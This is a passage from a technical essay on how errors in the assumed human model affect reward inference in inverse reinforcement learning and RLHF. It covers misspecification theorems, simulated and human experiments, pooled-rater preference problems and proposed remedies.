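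Setting a minimum size after removing the filler does help. Suppose the standardised form of each reward, before division by its length, has a length between two fixed positive limits. These forms make up a closed and bounded set, on which the Boltzmann model is continuous and gives different members different policies. A standard theorem of analysis then guarantees that, for every ε, some positive δ is small enough. That δ may be tiny, but Theorem 3 no longer rules it out. This assumes that the person cares about something by at least a definite amount, relative to the noise in their choices.

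### An error of 0.01 in the discount factor

Theorem 4 concerns models whose predictions, like the Boltzmann model's, do not change under potential shaping. Provided actions have some effect on what happens next, such a model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5 if the learner's discount factor differs at all from the person's. This holds whichever discount factor one uses to calculate the STARC distance.

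In the table, suppose the person discounts at 0.90 while the learner assumes 0.91. The person goes via s1 about 95% of the time, and the learner may well infer R₁, which fits perfectly. But the true reward could be R₂. At 0.91, someone with R₂ should take the direct route, which is worth 5 rather than −2. The learner would then have the preference backwards, and the STARC distance at 0.91 would be 1. A better rule for choosing among the rewards that fit would not help, because people with R₁ and R₂ behave identically. The same ambiguity produces the limit of 0.5, because when two rewards are 1 apart and the data can't separate them, any single answer is at least 0.5 from one of them.

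R₂ is R₁ plus a loan in which the person receives 900 now and repays 1,000 one step later. Someone who discounts at 0.90 is indifferent to the loan, while someone who discounts at 0.91 loses 10 by it. If the person's impatience is a mistake, 0.91 may be the right discount factor to judge by, in which case the learner has inferred the wrong reward. If impatience is part of what they want, 0.90 is the right factor and R₁ is a perfectly good answer. As with the habit of reaching to the left, we can't tell which it is from behaviour alone.

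Theorem 4 still applies when rewards are judged at the person's own discount factor. A learner that assumes 0.91 could also infer R₃, which fits the same behaviour but favours the direct route at 0.90. Here, though, the learner can guard against this, for instance by preferring the smallest reward that fits. Skalse's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argues that rules for choosing among fitting rewards cannot change the results much. That seems too pessimistic in this case, because the smallest reward that fits favours the route via s1 by 2.99 at 0.90, against a true figure of 3.

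Theorem 5 is the corresponding result for errors about the outcomes of actions, and relies on redistribution. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, adding 1,000 to one outcome and subtracting 1,000 from the other leaves the action's average value unchanged. If the probabilities are really 51% and 49%, the same change adds 20 to that value. Skalse and Abate also describe a grid on which a person who tries to move right slips diagonally two times out of three. One reward gives 1 for any movement to the right, straight or diagonal, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for each diagonal. Both average 1, so someone who slips will behave the same under either, but on a grid without slipping the two rewards favour opposite actions.

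### The property both papers depend on

In the three-state example, the person's preference for the route via s1, judged at 0.91, differs from the one that the learner infers by

(0.91 − 0.90) × r(s1 → s2)

For R₂ this is −10, enough to turn a preference of 3 into one of −7. If no reward can exceed 10 in size, the difference is at most 0.1, and halving the error in the discount factor halves that difference. If rewards can be of any size, a large enough r(s1 → s2) produces a large difference from any discount error, however small. Hong and colleagues' corollary includes a maximum reward, R_max, whereas Skalse and Abate's theorem does not limit the size of rewards.

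The corollary's bound also divides by c, the minimum curvature in the strong log-concavity condition. If the learner treats all three rewards as unknown, c is zero, because moving from R₁ to R₃, along the shaping direction for 0.91, doesn't change the model's prediction. The corollary then gives no bound, so it cannot contradict Theorem 4.

Strong log-concavity is in fact a version of the property in Theorem 2. Take the inequality that defines it and average over the actions that the model predicts for θ. The gradient term averages to zero, which leaves

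D_KL(π̃(θ) ‖ π̃(θ′)) ≥ (c/2)‖θ − θ′‖²

In words, parameters that are far apart always produce policies that are far apart. The substitution argument for Theorem 2 also works with the KL divergence. When the model fits the behaviour exactly, the argument gives ‖θ* − θ̃‖² ≤ (2/c)δ, which is Hong and colleagues' bound with the worst-case error δ in place of the average error. The condition that Skalse and Abate find opaque therefore requires much the same thing as their own theorem, with a different measure of distance between rewards.

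The choice of distance matters most for people who are nearly indifferent. When θ is 0.01 and the learner infers −0.01, the squared error is 0.0004, almost exactly what the bound allows, while the STARC distance is 1. For people with stronger preferences, a bound on the error also limits the STARC distance. If the inferred reward has length L after removing the filler, and is within e of the true reward, with e smaller than L, then the angle between the two rewards is at most arcsin(e/L). The STARC distance is therefore at most roughly e/(2L), so an error a tenth the size of the inferred reward gives a distance of at most about 0.05. The optimistic theorem does therefore give a guarantee about regret, provided that its assumptions hold and the inferred reward is large compared with the possible error.

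The pessimistic theorems cover the worst case over all rewards, so a single bad pair is enough to prove them. They don't show that a learner will usually go badly wrong when its discount factor is off by 0.01. The optimistic theorem avoids the bad pairs by assuming a positive c, which excludes flat directions such as shaping. Whether this assumption is legitimate depends on what one knows about the person before looking at their behaviour. For example, if one knows that the person has no loans, R₂ is not a concern.

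### What restricting the rewards can recover

The 2024 paper suggests restricting the set of rewards, and Skalse's thesis examines the idea at length. Most of the negative results still hold if only the true reward is restricted. For every true reward, even an ordinary one, another reward fits the same behaviour but is far from it after a change in the discount factor or the dynamics, and the learner may still choose that other reward. Theorem 3 is the exception, because its proof requires a true reward close to indifference.

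Restricting both the true reward and the learner's answers can make a wrong discount factor harmless. In one of the thesis's examples, every journey ends after two steps and only the second step carries a reward. A wrong discount factor then multiplies every possible gain by the same number, so it acts like a wrong temperature. In the three-state journey, suppose the learner knows that only the step from s1 to s2 has a reward, and that the person values it at 10. At a discount factor of 0.90, the log-odds of going via s1 are 9. A learner that assumes 0.91 infers 9/0.91 ≈ 9.89, which is about 1% too low but leaves the preference intact.

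Skalse calls his example "rather contrived" and suggests others for future work. If only one transition in the environment can carry a reward, no two rewards differ by shaping. If the reward depends only on the state and action, as in Hong and colleagues' setting, no two differ by redistribution alone, and he suggests that errors about the dynamics might then do less harm. They can still do some harm, because shaping adds the expected potential of the next state, and a learner with the wrong dynamics will get that expectation wrong.

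A looser restriction would cover more people: no reward exceeds some maximum size, filler included, and every reward exceeds some minimum size once the filler is removed. The argument that let the Boltzmann model avoid the conclusion of Theorem 3 then extends to the discount factor and the dynamics. If the learner also considers only rewards within these limits and finds an exact fit, the STARC error goes to zero as the modelling error does, though the argument doesn't establish how quickly.

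A prior can play the same role without completely ruling out any reward. Skalse and Abate propose choosing a set of likely rewards, such as simple ones or ones that are zero almost everywhere, and having the learner search there first. If there is a 95% probability that the true reward is in the set, any robustness result for the set holds with at least that probability. But the prior may be wrong about the people who matter. One that favours small, simple rewards will rank R₁ above R₂, so the learner will infer the wrong reward for borrowers.

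All of this assumes that people discount exponentially, with a single factor γ for every step. Much research in psychology and economics suggests that they discount hyperbolically instead, so that a day's delay matters more today than it would a year from now. In 2024, Skalse and Abate asked whether a result like Theorem 4 holds for such people. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting*, they have since studied a related question: what a learner could infer if it knew exactly how the person discounts. They find that behaviour generally does not determine the reward well enough to identify the correct optimal policy. A more realistic model of discounting would therefore remove one source of error, but it could leave the learner with more ambiguity than the exponential model appears to.

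## Evidence from demonstrations and from the comparisons used in RLHF

Hong and colleagues tested their bound on simulated people and then on ten real ones. The first simulations use three 8-by-4 gridworlds, each with walls, lava, a goal and a waypoint. The goal is worth θ = 3, which the learner doesn't know, and the waypoint is worth 1. Lava is worth nothing, and an agent that enters it stays there. On 30% of moves the agent goes in a direction it did not choose, so settling for a nearby waypoint can be sensible.

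The learner assumes a Boltzmann-rational person with correct beliefs and the correct discount factor, but the simulated person is either overconfident or short-sighted. An overconfident person underestimates the chance of slipping and heads for the goal even when the waypoint is closer and safer, so the learner overestimates the goal's value. A short-sighted person stops at the waypoint, so the learner underestimates the goal's value. Hong and colleagues increased each bias gradually from zero. Small KL divergences always came with small reward errors, and the reward error grew less than proportionally to the divergence. In one gridworld the reward error rose unusually fast with overconfidence, but the KL divergence did too, which made it a better predictor of the reward error than the size of the false belief.

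The second set of simulations uses Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. θ is the pad's horizontal position, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some simulated pilots had false beliefs about how much sideways acceleration a unit of thrust produces. For others, the experimenters stopped training early. The pattern was the same as in the gridworlds.

For the human test, Hong and colleagues simplified the controls, recorded ten people playing, and trained one policy to imitate their pooled play. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they moved far enough sideways. The imitation policy served as the true policy π*, and the assumed policy π̃ acted like π* with probability α and like a near-optimal pilot otherwise. As α rose, the model error and the reward error both fell.

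These tests are easier than the real problem. Each one infers a single number from a short list of candidates, 64 values between 1 and 4 in the gridworlds and 32 pad positions in Lunar Lander. The true goal value in the gridworlds is 3, so the learner can't be wrong by more than 2, however bad its human model. Because behaviour can reveal the number being inferred, the tests also exclude reward changes that don't affect behaviour, such as potential shaping, which Skalse and Abate's theorems rely on.

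Another weakness of the human test is that it improves the human model by mixing in the true policy. Moving a fraction α of the way to the true policy always removes at least that fraction of the KL divergence, and at α = 1 the divergence is zero. In practice, researchers will fix one bias at a time, which can make the inferred reward less accurate. Suppose that in the choice between A and B, a habit adds 1 to the log-odds of A and a misread label subtracts 1. A model with neither bias infers θ correctly, while a model that includes only the habit is off by 1. The KL divergence also rises, so the theorem still holds, but making a model more realistic can move it further from the true policy.

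### Larger errors in the human model

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) had already studied what happens when the human model is badly wrong. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. Their learner starts with a prior over possible rewards and updates it using observed behaviour. They scored the learner by log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the final probability it assigns to the true reward, so lower is better.

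A learner that wrongly assumed Boltzmann rationality did far worse than one with the correct model, and sometimes worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one example, a person on a grid can reach a small reward nearby or a larger one further off. The person plans at most four steps ahead, so they don't consider the larger reward and take the small one. The Boltzmann learner infers that the nearby reward can't be much smaller than the distant one.

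The irrationality often did no harm, and sometimes helped, when the learner knew about it. In a driving simulation, a driver wants to merge into a lane between two slower cars. The learner knows how far ahead the driver plans and must infer which of four weights the driver puts on keeping up speed.

| Driver's planning horizon | Log loss |
|---|---|
| 3 steps | 0.690 |
| 5 steps | 0.824 |
| 7 steps | 1.383 |

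Guessing among four equally likely weights gives a log loss of ln 4 ≈ 1.386, so the learner got almost no information from the most far-sighted driver, who merges in nearly the same way whatever the weight. Short-sighted drivers who care a lot about speed try to overtake by going off the road, and the others merge. The log loss of 0.690 is about what we would expect if this difference in behavior splits the four weights into two pairs, and 0.824 is what we would expect if it singles out one of the four.

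Chan and colleagues thus found that the wrong assumption harmed reward inference much more than the irrationality itself did. This is compatible with the later bound, which allows a large reward error when the model error is large. They also found that the human model need not be exact. A learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength often beat the Boltzmann learner, and so did one that mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting.

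A learner can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging makes it the only one they notice. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered a cheaper, larger packet will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

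Some errors about which options a person had are harmless on average. Suppose the best option is one that the person has and the robot's model includes, so the person picks it whatever else is available. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss in this case is zero if the robot is as likely to assume too many alternatives as too few. In their gridworld experiments, the robot lost 0.04 on average when it assumed too few and gained 0.04 when it assumed too many.

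The worst errors occurred when the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available to the person and also overlooked some options the person did have. The average loss was then 2.06, and the largest was 24.7. In one case, the person had two bad routes across lava and took the slightly better one. Every alternative the robot assumed the person had was shorter and crossed less lava, so it inferred that the person liked long walks and lava. Even in this class the median loss was zero, so a few large losses account for the average.

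Assuming that a shopper notices both packets of peanuts, when they notice only the flashy one, is a large error in the human model. If the cheaper packet is worth 3 more to the shopper, the Boltzmann model gives the flashy one a probability of less than 5%, but the shopper buys it every time. This makes the KL divergence about 3.05, seven times that of the habit of size 2 in the choice between A and B. A guarantee for small KL divergences therefore doesn't cover every assumption that sounds nearly right.

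### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two outputs of a language model and pick the better one. Developers fit a reward model to these choices and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Hong and colleagues do not analyse RLHF, but their argument applies to it with one change.

The usual human model is the Bradley–Terry model, the two-option Boltzmann formula with σ = 1. For a prompt x and outputs y and y′,

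P(y preferred to y′) = 1/(1 + e^(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′))))

Here the prompt and the pair of outputs make up the state. As in IRL, developers fit r by maximum likelihood, minimising the average of −log P over the recorded choices. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that this average equals a constant plus a KL divergence between the true choice probabilities and the fitted ones, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. So with unlimited data, the fitted model is the Bradley–Terry model closest to how people choose, which may not be the one closest to what they want.

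To find what plays the part of c, the curvature constant in the bound, suppose the reward is linear, r = θ·φ(x, y), where φ lists measurable features of an output. Let z be the difference between the features of the two outputs. The model then depends only on θ·z, and differentiating −log P twice along a direction v of length 1 gives P(1 − P)(v·z)². Averaging over the comparisons and taking the flattest direction gives

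c = min_v E[P(1 − P)(v·z)²]

with P taking its least favourable values between θ* and θ̃. As before, P(1 − P) is small when a choice is nearly certain. The other factor measures how much the two outputs differ along v.

A single comparison has no curvature at right angles to z, so with two or more parameters, the strong log-concavity that Hong and colleagues require of every action always fails. But the bound only needs the average to curve in every direction, which it can do if the comparisons are varied enough.

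For example, suppose outputs differ in accuracy and length, and each component of z is +1 or −1. If the two vary independently and no choice is more lopsided than 80 to 20, c is at least 0.16. If the longer output is also the more accurate one in 99% of pairs, the average of (v·z)² falls to 0.02 in the direction that trades accuracy against length, and c falls to between 0.0032 and 0.005. For an average KL divergence of 0.01, the guaranteed limit on the squared error then rises from 0.125 to as much as 6.25. The learner can infer that people like long, accurate answers but has little evidence about which quality they like, so a language model trained on its reward could learn to pad its answers.

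Developers choose the pairs, which gives them an advantage here over someone who only watches behaviour. They would raise c by comparing short accurate answers with long inaccurate ones, or by avoiding pairs where the choice is obvious.

Real data may not be varied enough. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, study the later stage, which optimises a language model for a reward linear in its features. They prove that training can recover the exact parameters if the features vary in every direction, but note that limited prompts often prevent this in practice. Under a weaker condition, they show only that the language model earns nearly the best possible reward.

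Flat directions can still do harm, because optimisation pushes the policy towards outputs the reward model rates highly, including types that nobody compared. Zhu and colleagues prove that a policy trained on the maximum-likelihood reward can fail even though the estimate converges. Training on a pessimistic estimate, which lowers the scores of outputs whose reward is uncertain, works better if the data cover the right outputs.

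### Raters who want different things

A reward model's input usually doesn't include who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects the choices but is missing from the input "hidden context". In their example, a chatbot advises school students on college admissions. Its developers ask users whether they like seeing information about the Pell Grant, US aid for low-income students. Most of the users come from richer families and would rather see something else.

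Suppose 80% of users value other content 1 unit more than the grant information, and the remaining 20% value the grant information 10 units more. On average, the grant information is better by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. If everyone picks what they prefer, other content wins 80% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry fit gives it a reward that is higher by ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so the chatbot will leave out the grant information.

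None of these users made a mistake, and the model fits their choices perfectly. But if the average value is taken as the true reward, the human model is badly wrong. It predicts that the grant information will win 77% of comparisons, but the information actually wins 20%, which gives a KL divergence of 0.72. The upper bound on the squared error is then about 9.0, and the actual squared error is 6.7.

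A better estimator can't solve this, because the choices don't show how strongly anyone feels. If the low-income students preferred the grant information by only 2 units, the average would favour other content by 0.4, yet every choice would be the same. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average value from such data. Under mild conditions, pooling does preserve that ranking if the variation between raters is independent and follows the same distribution for every output. The example doesn't meet this requirement, because the value of the grant information varies much more between students than the value of other content does.

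They prove that when there are more than two outputs and every pair is equally common in the data, the fitted reward ranks outputs by their Borda count, which is an output's average probability of winning against the others. Suppose 60% of raters rank three outputs A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, an average of 60%. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and 100% with C, an average of 70%, so the reward model puts B first although most raters prefer A. Without C, it would put A first. The inferred preference between two outputs can therefore depend on which other outputs the developers included.

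Pooled choices may not fit any reward. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example with three raters, each with a consistent ranking, whose pooled choices favour the first output over the second, the second over the third, and the third over the first, each time by two to one. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three outputs the same reward. This failure is visible in the data, unlike the one in the grant example, but identifying the different types of rater is harder. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a result by Qin and colleagues that this requires rankings of three or more outputs rather than comparisons of two.

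If i beats j at least half the time and j beats k at least half the time, Bradley–Terry implies that i beats k at a rate at least as high as the larger of those two rates. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests this rule on language models, which now often replace human raters. It finds statistically significant violations for every combination of model and dataset in the study, and rules out sampling noise as the cause. This doesn't show how far human raters depart from the rule.

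Siththaranjan and colleagues studied how pooling human raters' judgments affects a reward model. They used a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, in which raters judged half of the response pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They trained reward models on each half and on both together, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

| Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
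|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

Harmful answers to such prompts are often helpful in the narrow sense, and the combined model has no information about which standard a rater was using.

### Remedies for a wrong preference model

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each output a range of possible values instead of one. Features of the outputs explained 53% of the variation in value on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data, against 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone, so the method detected the mixture without any labels. Judging outputs by the bottom 1% of their range cut the preference for harmful answers to 13.4% in the better of two versions, with helpfulness accuracy at 66.2%. Without this caution, the same version preferred the harmful answer 32.1%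 of the time, more often than the ordinary model, so the gain came from the caution. Caution suits jailbreaks, where the disputed answers should be avoided, but it might not suit the Pell Grant example, where some students badly need the disputed answer.

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, aim to tolerate errors in the preference model. They estimate how often people would prefer a new language model's outputs to those of the reference model that produced the data:

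estimated win rate = predicted win rate + reweighted average of (actual choice − predicted choice)

A recorded output gets more weight if the new model is more likely than the reference model to produce it. The second term cancels any error in the predictions, and it averages to zero when the predictions are right, whatever the weights. The estimate therefore converges to the true value if either the preference model or the assumed reference model is correct. When both are slightly wrong, the bias depends on the product of their errors, so it is much smaller than either error.

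In a test with film reviews, Xu and colleagues replaced the preference model with random numbers, and the estimate still became accurate with enough data as long as the reference model was right. They also trained language models to maximise the estimated win rate. On a summarisation task judged by GPT-4o, the models' summaries beat those of seven rival methods in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On Anthropic's dialogue data, the version that uses Bradley–Terry won 57% of comparisons against standard RLHF.

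The method corrects errors in predicting choices but does not address the problem with pooling. A win rate is a kind of Borda count, with the reference model's outputs as the opponents. Other content does win 80% of comparisons with the grant information, so even a perfect estimate of the win rate would lead the chatbot to leave that information out.

Another approach is to change how people answer. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of short paths for a vehicle on a grid. The reward is −1 for each move, 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching the goal. Under the standard preference model, people compare the rewards collected along each path, so they may prefer a detour to a coin. Under a rival model, they compare regret, meaning how far each path falls short of the best possible decisions, so they prefer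 to head for the goal. The experimenters knew the true reward function and taught it to everyone beforehand, so they could measure how well each model predicted the choices.

The regret model described people's natural choices better than the standard model, which assumes that people compare collected rewards. In one experiment, the regret model fitted untrained people's choices more closely than the standard model fitted the choices of people trained to make that comparison. The difference matters most for tasks with many steps, because the two models largely coincide when people compare single responses, as in most RLHF for language models.

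Training people to follow either model made their choices on the same task fit that model significantly better, with ten people in each group. On a new task, training in the standard model still improved the fit, but training in the regret model did not, perhaps because calculating regret tired people out. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" also moved choices slightly towards the standard model.

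Better-fitting choices usually led to better rewards, but not when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained people in the standard model and tested them on the same task. Their choices fitted that model better than untrained people's did, yet the rewards inferred from them led to worse behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the reward being hard to identify from such comparisons under the standard model. In terms of the bound, the model error fell, but c was probably too small for this to help.
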